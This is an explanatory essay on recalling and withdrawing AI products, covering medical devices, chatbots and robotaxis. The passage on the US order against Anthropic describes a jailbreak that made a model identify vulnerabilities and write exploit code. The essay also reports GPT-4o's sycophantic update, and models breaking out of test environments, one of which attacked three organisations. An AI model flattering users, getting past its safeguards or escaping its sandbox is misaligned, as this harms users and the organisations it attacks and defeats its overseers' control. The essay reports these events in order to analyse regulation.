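If the FDA wanted to withdraw an AI device, it would have trouble working out whether patients would be better off. The August 2026 paper *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that almost nobody has checked whether these tools improve patients' health. Withdrawing a pacemaker would obviously cause harm, but without software that marks suspicious spots on a scan, doctors might miss more tumours or might do just as well. The usual reluctance to withdraw a device is much harder to justify when nobody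 has shown that it helps patients.

### Approving updates in advance

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance, and the FDA aims to decide within 90 days of its own review time. A hospital whose software has started to miss fractures could therefore wait months for a fix that needs clearance.

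In December 2022 Congress gave manufacturers another route, the predetermined change control plan, which they submit along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and assesses their benefits and risks. A protocol in the plan specifies the data the manufacturer will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests each new version must pass and how updates will reach users. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any version that follows it without seeking further authorisation.

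Suppose a program finds collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and hospitals discover that it misses too many on a new make of scanner. The plan might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the retrained version finds at least 92% of cases overall and 90% on each make, with no more false alarms than before. If retraining and testing took three weeks, hospitals could have the repair then. If it also needed a new clearance that took the full 90 days, they would wait about 16 weeks.

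The tests in the plan also give some protection against regressions. The FDA can require a separate pass mark for each group of patients, so that an update that helps most people can't make the software worse for a few. The manufacturer must agree to these marks before it knows how the new version performs, which removes the temptation to lower them later.

But a plan covers only the changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and it saves only the time spent waiting for the FDA, which isn't always the cause of a delay. It would probably have done little for Tandem's users, because manufacturers can already make many bug fixes without a new clearance if they only restore the device to its approved specification. Tandem released its first repair within about six weeks and then took almost five months to produce one that worked.

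Giving up the second review also carries a risk. If the manufacturer's test images don't resemble those of the patients hospitals see, every version can pass and still fail in use, and no one outside the company will have looked at it again. As a safeguard, Lee and colleagues suggest a clearance that expires unless the manufacturer produces evidence from real use, which would fit well with these plans. No published study seems to have compared how quickly manufacturers repair devices with and without a plan.

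### Better devices or better records

Much of the FDA's work after a recall begins is record-keeping, and it struggles to keep up. Its staff told GAO that they are short-staffed and so often don't review manufacturers' progress reports or check in person whether hospitals have acted. The agency aims to close a recall within three months of the manufacturer finishing its work. It missed that target in 74% of the cases GAO examined, compared with 51% in the late 2000s. Class I recalls took an average of 263 working days to close.

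This delay can hurt patients. One of the groups GAO interviewed said that people may avoid a device with an open recall and choose a less helpful treatment, even though the manufacturer has already corrected the fault. Avoiding the device then causes substitute harm without making patients safer.

The FDA also has little control over how manufacturers carry out recalls they start themselves. It can recommend changes but can't require them unless it begins the mandatory procedure. In one case, a manufacturer wanted to change a device's instructions, but the FDA thought the company should remove the device instead. The manufacturer agreed to remove it after several teleconferences, but it could have refused.

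There is some evidence that FDA oversight does help. In 2023 an FDA inspector found that a company hadn't reported that its warming blankets had burned patients. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December. This was slow, but without the inspection the FDA might never have learned of the burns. The FDA also uses its recall data to decide which factories to inspect, so the records have some influence on how companies make devices. In late 2024 it began to publish early alerts about the most dangerous faults, in one case three working days after the manufacturer started its recall.

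The three cases support a similarly modest view. Abbott and Tandem eventually released working corrections, and Baxter's pumps had to be removed from hospitals. None of the cases provides good evidence that the FDA's action made the company's next product safer. Manufacturers began more than 1,000 recalls in 2024, but the total isn't good evidence either, because a rising count could mean worse devices, more devices or more honest companies.

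As with Waymo's school-bus repair, rates of harm before and after each update would be more useful than counts. The FDA receives two to four million reports of problems a year but usually doesn't know how many people were using the product at the time. Tandem could have supplied that number, because its app can upload data from the pump. If in April it had published the rates of unexpected shutdowns with versions 2.7 and 2.7.1, users might have learned of the failed repair four months before Tandem wrote to them about it.

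## Withdrawing a general-purpose AI model

Hospitals had two years to replace Baxter's infusion pumps, but the developer of a chatbot can withdraw it from every user in one evening, because most chatbots run only on computers the developer owns or rents. The model behind a chatbot usually serves many other products too. A general-purpose model can draft letters, write software and summarise patients' records, so withdrawing it over a fault in one kind of work also stops all the others.

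### What a developer can switch off

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the developer hosts the model, the weights stay on its servers and users send requests through an app or an API, a connection that lets other companies build the model into their own products. Every request passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can refuse some and answer the rest.

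The developer can remove one version of the model and keep another, or switch off one function, such as browsing the web. It can also block a class of users if it can identify them. Blocking a country is less reliable because the developer usually infers a user's location from their internet address, and a virtual private network (VPN) makes the user appear to be somewhere else.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sorts these options into five groups.

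| Group | Examples | What users keep |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Blocking particular users, or serving only an approved list | Full service for those still allowed in |
| Frequency limits | Capping requests per hour, or the number of users or applications | The same service, but less of it |
| Capability limits | Filtering dangerous outputs, or stopping customers from retraining the model | Any work that doesn't need the missing ability |
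| Use restrictions | Banning high-stakes uses, or cutting the model off from other software | The permitted uses |
| Shutdown | Leaving the market, cutting the power, destroying the model, or pausing until an independent review | Nothing, unless they have a fallback |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the think tank's invented scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and political agitators then use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. In the other scenario, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers letting approved customers keep access but withdraws the model completely, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

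O'Brien and his colleagues accept that a shutdown can break customers' products and, in some industries, cost lives. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on them. The think tank expects companies to hesitate more to withdraw a model once many products rely on it, and recommends that developers put the right to impose limits in their contracts and agree fallbacks with customers beforehand. Its follow-up, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the five groups unchanged.

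### Why published weights cannot be called back

None of this works once a developer has published the weights. A downloaded copy runs on its owner's computer and doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer can't update it, count it or turn it off. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can remove a published model's safeguards by training it further. O'Brien and colleagues call their own restrictions largely unenforceable for such models.

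In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing a model called LLaMA with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted them, but people who already had the files could keep and share them.

Deleting 99% of a model's copies would remove nearly all the harm from a fault that causes accidents in ordinary use. Tesla's Autopilot recall reached about that share of cars. But if 10,000 people have downloaded a model and the danger is that someone will use it to design a weapon, the 100 remaining copies may be as bad as all 10,000, because the people who refuse to delete it are likely to include those with the worst intentions.

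A regulator can still make copies harder to find and run by asking websites to stop offering the weights and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only if they apply at the right chokepoints. Such measures might keep a dangerous model out of popular products, but the decision to publish the weights matters most because nobody can reverse it.

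### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It acted under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets data protection authorities limit or ban processing. The Garante found that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and did not check whether users were old enough.

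The order concerned data, but OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante set its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a clear notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for that training. It also had to ask users' ages and submit a plan for checking them. The Garante gave OpenAI until the end of April to meet most of the conditions, and the service returned on 28 April.

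The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the sudden ban to measure how much programmers relied on ChatGPT. For *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. Programmers in Italy and elsewhere had produced similar amounts on the working days before the ban. The economists compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, so they could rule out causes that affected all of Europe.

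Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban on ChatGPT and then recovered. GitHub activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as adding a member to a project, stayed essentially the same, which suggests that the ban caused the fall. The main measure of output was releases, or finished versions of a program. Programmers don't publish one every day, so some of the missing releases may only have been delayed.

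The recovery was probably quick largely because people got round the ban. The economists compared Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, in Italy with those in a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same pattern before the ban. After the ban, Italians used tools for getting round it significantly more. Those who did still gave OpenAI their data, so the order did not protect everyone it covered.

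A later paper by the same economists, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), studied more than 36,000 users and found a more mixed effect. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones got less routine work done. GitHub's AI assistant, which also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. The 50% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a country would lose if every such tool disappeared.

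Within four weeks, OpenAI responded to the order by changing its notices, adding an age question for Italian users and giving people across the EU a form for objecting to the use of their data. But the conditions did not require it to retrain the model, which came back with whatever it had learned from the disputed data. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company said it would appeal.

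The Garante used the same power in January 2025 against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model. Those copies mattered little in this case, because the Garante was worried about what DeepSeek did with users' data, and a copy running on someone's own computer doesn't send DeepSeek any data.

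### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that the model had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and agreeing with almost anything they wrote. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced negative emotions.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the fault to several changes that had each looked useful alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users often rate agreement highly, and the new signal weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check. Results from automatic tests and a trial with a small share of users looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the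 update anyway.

On 27 April OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem within hours. The next day it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was in general use for about four days. As with the A320, a working earlier version was available. But OpenAI could restore it everywhere itself, and it did so without an order from a regulator.

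The rollback was a good remedy for a regression, but the previous version had its own problems. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies causing his death. He died two weeks before the faulty update came out, and a rollback can only remove what the update added.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including sycophancy, as reasons to stop a release. It did not publish an estimate of how many people the update had harmed or how often either version flattered users. Outsiders could see that the company had reversed the update, but they couldn't measure the improvement.

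### The US order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Three days later the US Commerce Department made the company withdraw both.

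The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect at once. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A developer can only restrict a class of users if it can recognise them, and the company had no quick way of checking its users' nationality, so Anthropic cut off everyone, Americans included. As with the Garante's order, the withdrawal went much further than the wording required.

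According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the US government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company had roughly 90 minutes to suspend access to Fable 5. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a message about once a minute. He lost access at 9:59 pm and received an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Fable 5 had been out for three days, so the figure probably includes everyone who could have used it.

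Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to repair or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter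 calling the threat overstated.

The order was a precaution, not a penalty for a proven harm, so the question is whether it made people safer. Neither side has publicly identified anyone hurt by the jailbreak, and the Commerce Department did not find that Anthropic had broken a rule.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the withdrawal reduced harm very little, because anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 in this way could have switched to another model that evening. In the net-harm formula, the substitute would have been about as dangerous as Fable 5, while everyone else lost a useful tool. However, Anthropic had a stake in the results because it had lost business, and its tests cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so officials could reasonably fear that the jailbreak would also work on harder targets. Anthropic says that the jailbreak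 exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and the government does not appear to have published any evidence that it did.

A pause of a few days to settle that question would have been easy to defend. Withdrawing both models for every use is harder to justify. Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a capability limit, a new filter that blocks the reported technique and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. While building the filter, Anthropic might have sent all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 and left Fable 5 available for everything else. But that would have required Anthropic to recognise such requests, and its ability to do so was in doubt.

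### How the models came back

Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted a set of trusted American organisations from the licence requirement for the model. *Fable5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026), in the trade publication Capacity, puts their number at about 100. The department could name these organisations, but nobody could vet all of Fable 5's users. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

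According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised officials computing power for their research and early access to its most capable new models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. It did not say what would count as a breach, and it offered no hearing or appeal.

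The new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it offers less protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and the company monitors for repeated attempts at misuse. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so some of the disruption from the order continued after the models came back.

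The legal basis was weak in places. One of the two provisions Commerce relied on concerns the risk that technology will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown also points to three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the department's export bureau did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to change that. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of the bureau told Congress in July that the bureau had not consulted other agencies and did not have to.

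Ten days before the letter, the US government issued an executive order on voluntary cooperation that disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models. It has since written a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. After what happened in June, a developer may well feel unable to refuse a voluntary request. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to avoid a long dispute.

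Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a procedure for orders to withdraw a model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues for much the same. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Such a process can still allow quick action. California's DMV, for example, can restrict a robotaxi fleet before holding a hearing.

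### What the European Union can order

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model meet its legal duties, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one that could have large effects across the EU. Before the Commission makes any of these requests, its AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

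Providers also have procedural rights. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to an EU regulation on product safety checks, which normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. The authority can skip this step in an emergency.

Although the law uses the word "request", the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model.

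The first cases may come soon. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies questions in October. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

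*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would be an odd remedy, because the agents escaped from the companies' own test systems. Taking a finished model away from European customers would not make those systems more secure, and it might leave the developer with more computing power for internal tests. A binding commitment to isolate the test systems and let outsiders inspect them would address the danger directly, and a fine could punish the failure without cutting off anyone's service.

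### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have sometimes made companies destroy models, not just withdraw them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered this when a company trained a model on data it had obtained or kept unlawfully. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had deceptively collected Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it.

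The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, required the company to delete the face recognition models it had developed with customers' pictures. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its face recognition feature and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had to delete those photos as well.

In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, agreed to delete the system's models and stop using the technology for surveillance for five years.

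The argument for deleting the model is that a company that has to delete only the data keeps what it gained from that data. A fine may be smaller than the model's value, so the company could still profit from breaking the law. Deleting the model removes the gain without anyone having to calculate its value.

The argument for deleting a model is strongest when the model is small, has one purpose, and was trained on one source of unlawful data. The FTC does not appear to have ordered the destruction of a large general-purpose model. If a thousandth of such a model's training text were unlawful, deleting the model would also destroy everything it had learned from the rest, and every product built on it would stop working. Removing only the influence of the unlawful text is difficult, because training spreads that influence across the model's weights. A court could instead set a deadline for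 the developer to train a replacement without the unlawful text, and let the old model run until then while charging the developer whatever profit it makes from it.

That compromise would be wrong if the model revealed people's private records, since the harm would continue every day. A deletion order comes too late if the developer has published the weights, or if customers have trained their own models on the original's answers.

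### When hospitals, firms and public bodies rely on one model

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after three days, about as long as Galactica had been available. Most customers could return to the model they had used the week before, but Capacity still describes companies scrambling for alternatives. Withdrawing a model after two years of use would be much more disruptive. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic also had to cut off allied governments from a model that mattered to their security.

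Exempting hospitals and other essential services from a withdrawal suits only some faults, so the regulator has to establish whose use causes the harm before it grants exemptions. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, a hospital can safely keep using it, provided it keeps its account secure. If the model sometimes outputs made-up drug doses, the hospital should be the first to stop using it for prescriptions, while a games company could carry on.

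A notice period gives customers time to change systems, but the fault continues in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty model causes 3 serious errors a week across a country's hospitals. Switching it off without warning would cause a further 40 errors in total as staff improvise, and each week of notice would halve that number.

| Weeks of notice | Errors from the fault | Errors from the changeover | Total |
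|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Three weeks' notice is best in this case. If the fault caused 30 errors a week, even one week's notice would raise the total number of errors from 40 to 50, so the regulator should act at once. Notice is also dangerous when the fault is a jailbreak, because attackers would learn how long they have left to use it. In that case, the regulator could immediately block the affected function or new accounts and give notice only for the rest.

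A backup changes the calculation more than notice does. If the hospitals already had a second model that their staff had tested, a sudden switch might cause only 4 errors instead of 40. Immediate withdrawal would then be best even for the milder fault, because a week's notice would prevent 2 of those errors but allow 3 others.

The backup has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong. Another model from the same developer was enough in June 2026, when Anthropic's older models stayed available, but it would not help if a regulator suspended the whole company. A rival's model may share the fault, as Anthropic's tests suggested, or run in the same data centres. It will also respond differently to the same instructions, so a contract for it is not enough if a hospital has never tried it on real work. Rivals also need spare capacity, or their services may fail when a large developer's customers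 all switch to them on the same evening.

Spencer Fane advises companies to cover these matters in their contracts. A supplier that builds its product on one model should show that it can substitute another and promptly warn customers of any threatened government order. During a suspension, customers should get lower fees and help with moving, and if it lasts long enough, a right to leave the contract. Large firms can negotiate such terms, but a small clinic probably can't, so public bodies that buy AI services may have to insist on them for everyone.

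One objection to giving notice and protecting customers from losses is that withdrawal then deters developers less. A developer with three weeks' notice keeps earning money and has time to lobby against the order, and customers who lose nothing may not press it to be more careful. The objection to notice is partly right, so a regulator should allow only as much notice as users need and could bar the developer from taking on new customers during that period.

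The threat of withdrawing a general-purpose AI model deters its developer more when customers have backups. Customers who can move to a rival in a day may not come back, so the developer has more to lose from a withdrawal. When hospitals that rely on the model have no alternative, the developer can expect the regulator to give in, so the threat doesn't deter it. Withdrawal can be hard even when no regulator is involved. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in ChatGPT without warning, and so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

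## What must be shown before a fleet returns

Anthropic could test its new filter while Fable 5 was offline, because a chatbot receives the same kind of text in a test as in service. A robotaxi company has no test that matches city driving as closely. Its best evidence of safety comes from ordinary driving with nobody at the wheel. A suspension stops that driving, so extending the suspension doesn't produce more evidence. Cruise had to satisfy the DMV about the cause of the dragging, the repair and its own candour without any more driverless trips.

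### The rule of three

Suppose a fault causes r events per mile at random, and the fleet drives n miles. The chance of seeing no events is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is 3. A fleet that drives n miles without an event can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above

3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If one event happens, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

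Under rules the California DMV adopted in 2026, a company applying for its first permit to deploy light vehicles must certify 50,000 miles of autonomous testing on public roads. Completing those miles without an injury crash rules out only injury-crash rates above one per 16,700 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles. A fleet with twice that crash rate would have a 69% chance of finishing the test without one.

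According to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company must test for a total of at least 100,000 miles, first with a driver and then without one, before it can offer driverless commercial service. The DMV also asks for reports of collisions, hard braking and immobilised cars, and for a written safety case.

A company that already has a permit needs 25,000 more test miles to add a new type of road. That distance would rule out only rates above one event per 8,300 miles. The rules set no minimum mileage for returning from a suspension.

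The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would need to rule out various rates if each car drove 1,000 miles a week, roughly what Waymo's cars do. The largest fleet has 3,871 cars, the number in Waymo's June 2026 recall.

| Rate to rule out | Clean miles needed | 20 cars | 200 cars | 3,871 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes at the human rate | 0.8 million | 40 weeks | 4 weeks | under 2 days |
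| Waymo's school-bus citations, one per 1.5 million miles | 4.5 million | 4 years | 5 months | 8 days |
| Cruise's dragging fault, at one per 10 million miles | 30 million | 29 years | 3 years | 8 weeks |
| Deaths at the human rate | 275 million | 264 years | 26 years | 16 months |

The last mileage figure comes from *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for making self-driving cars easier to verify. Only a large fleet can collect this much evidence in a reasonable time, and a regulator that doubts the repair won't want a large fleet on the road.

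### Counting encounters instead of miles

Ordinary driving rarely tests for a fault that appears only at closed lanes. Suppose a fleet meets a lane closure once every 2,000 miles. It would have to drive 6 million miles to meet 3,000 closures, but a test team can send its cars directly to them. If the cars handle all 3,000 correctly, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 1,000 closures, or less than one failure per 2 million miles of ordinary driving.

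Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, compare scenario-based testing with ordinary driving mathematically and find that neither is always better. If engineers divide their tests equally among 20 kinds of scene, each kind gets 5% of the tests. They are then more likely to find a fault confined to one kind than they would be by ordinary driving if that kind makes up much less than 5% of real driving, and less likely if it makes up much more. After a suspension, engineers usually know which kind matters, so they can concentrate their tests on it.

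This works only for the known fault. Zhao and colleagues also cite an old study of large IBM systems, in which over 60% of the bugs would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A developer who reports fixing 300 bugs during a suspension may therefore have made the cars hardly any safer.

The tests must also differ from one another, because driving past the same cones 50 times is closer to one test than to 50. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor doubts that successive miles are independent.

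### When earlier miles still count

Identical copies of a driving system can pool their clean records, while a banned human driver can't use anyone else's. In a week, 200 cars running the same version produce as much evidence as one car would in nearly four years. Pooling doesn't work when the cars have different sensors or software.

Evidence from past driving may also stop applying over time. *Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the earlier statistics. If so, a company that updates its software every month would never collect 275 million miles on one version, and even Waymo's long record would be no evidence of how next month's cars will perform.

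Other researchers try to keep some of the earlier evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that count safe driving before an update as evidence for the new version, assuming the update is an improvement. Prior knowledge can also shorten the test. In an example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), it reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million if nobody dies. But if there are 43 deaths, the same cautious method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives.

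A suspended company has weak grounds for counting miles driven on older software, or for using prior confidence in its cars to reduce the mileage required. Waymo's August 2025 release was presumably meant as an improvement, but it made the cars pass stopped school buses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that prior knowledge can make the mileage feasible if confidence in the cars is already fairly high, but a suspension usually means that it isn't. The regulator should count in full only miles driven on the version that will return, and accept older miles for parts of the driving that the developer can show the update did not change.

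### Evidence from outside ordinary service

Replaying recorded incidents is the easiest check. Engineers feed the sensor data from each incident to the new software and see whether it responds correctly. If it doesn't, the repair is not ready. But if the new software brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded traffic still moves as it did before, so the replay can't show what would have happened next. The developer may also have tuned the repair to those recordings, so the regulator should withhold some incidents from the developer and use them for the test.

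On a closed track, engineers can test a real car with a dummy pedestrian or a row of cones, and repeat a dangerous scene without endangering anyone. But they can stage only a limited number of scenes, and artificial conditions may differ from real ones. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) argues that simulated rain, however repeatable, needs checking against real rain.

Supervised driving tests cars on real streets, with a trained person ready to take over. If that person brakes just before a closed lane, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself. The number of takeovers is also a crude measure of safety, because many have nothing to do with it. Supervised tests may also miss faults in remote support, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

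A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It can cover dangers too rare to appear in any test, and it makes the developer state its assumptions. California requires one that covers topics including cybersecurity and the safety of the AI, and the DMV may consult outside experts about it. But one wrong assumption can undermine the whole argument, as happened with the 737 MAX when Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly.

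An independent audit can check the assumptions and the company's honesty, which driving tests don't measure. Its value depends on who pays the auditors and what they can see, as the report by Cruise's own lawyers showed. Auditors chosen by the regulator, with direct access to the cars' data, would be more convincing.

### How well simulation predicts the road

A developer can simulate thousands of variations on an incident overnight, but the simulated cars, sensors and pedestrians only approximate real ones.

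Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested two driving programs for a small model car on the same indoor courses in reality and in a simulator. The first program used a depth sensor to find obstacles and then planned a path. On a difficult course, it failed 4 of 8 real runs and none of the 8 simulated ones. The second program steered directly from camera images. On the same difficult course, it failed all 5 simulated runs but none of the real ones. In an unfamiliar room, it failed all 3 real runs and passed all 3 simulated ones.

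When the researchers gave the first program the obstacles' true positions, it completed every run in both settings. Its failures had therefore come from perception errors that the simulator did not reproduce. When the researchers kept the real car and its sensors but inserted virtual objects into the sensor data, the number of failures matched the real number in all three cases. These few dozen runs with a toy car show that a simulator can be wrong in both directions, but they don't establish how accurate Waymo's simulator is.

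The wider research gives regulators little to rely on. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions. Far more compared sensor data or images, but a more realistic image doesn't necessarily make a test's verdict more accurate. The review calls for paired tests that run the same software through the same scene in simulation and in reality, with a full count of how often the two results disagree.

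Zhao and colleagues show how a regulator could use such pairs. In their hypothetical example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenes (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The assessor wants 95% confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but gets only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated scenes raises the confidence to 91%, and the simulator passes only after engineers improve it.

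This check works for near misses, which are fairly common. A small road sample will usually contain no rare failures, so a simulator that also misses them would pass. Developers also tend to run their real tests where the danger is lowest. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes real trials at only about 6 metres per second, in conditions where the simulation predicted success. Comparing the simulation with the real data still exposed a defect that neither had revealed alone.

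A clean simulation is therefore a good reason to begin supervised driving, and a poor reason to return the whole fleet to service.

### A staged return

A regulator can address the shortage of evidence by letting the fleet return in stages, each large enough to produce the evidence that justifies the next. The 2026 paper on operational data describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at one stage supports a cautious prediction for the next.

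In an invented example, a fleet has 4,000 cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week and meet a closed lane every 2,000 miles. Before the repair, the fleet drove into one closure in 250, or eight a week. A good repair would reduce this to one in 10,000, and one that only half worked would reduce it to one in 500. The cars have already passed the replays, simulations and track tests.

| Stage | Closures met | Stop at | Chance of stopping a good repair | Chance of passing a half repair |
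|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 supervised cars, 4 weeks | 3,000 | second failure | 4% | 2% |
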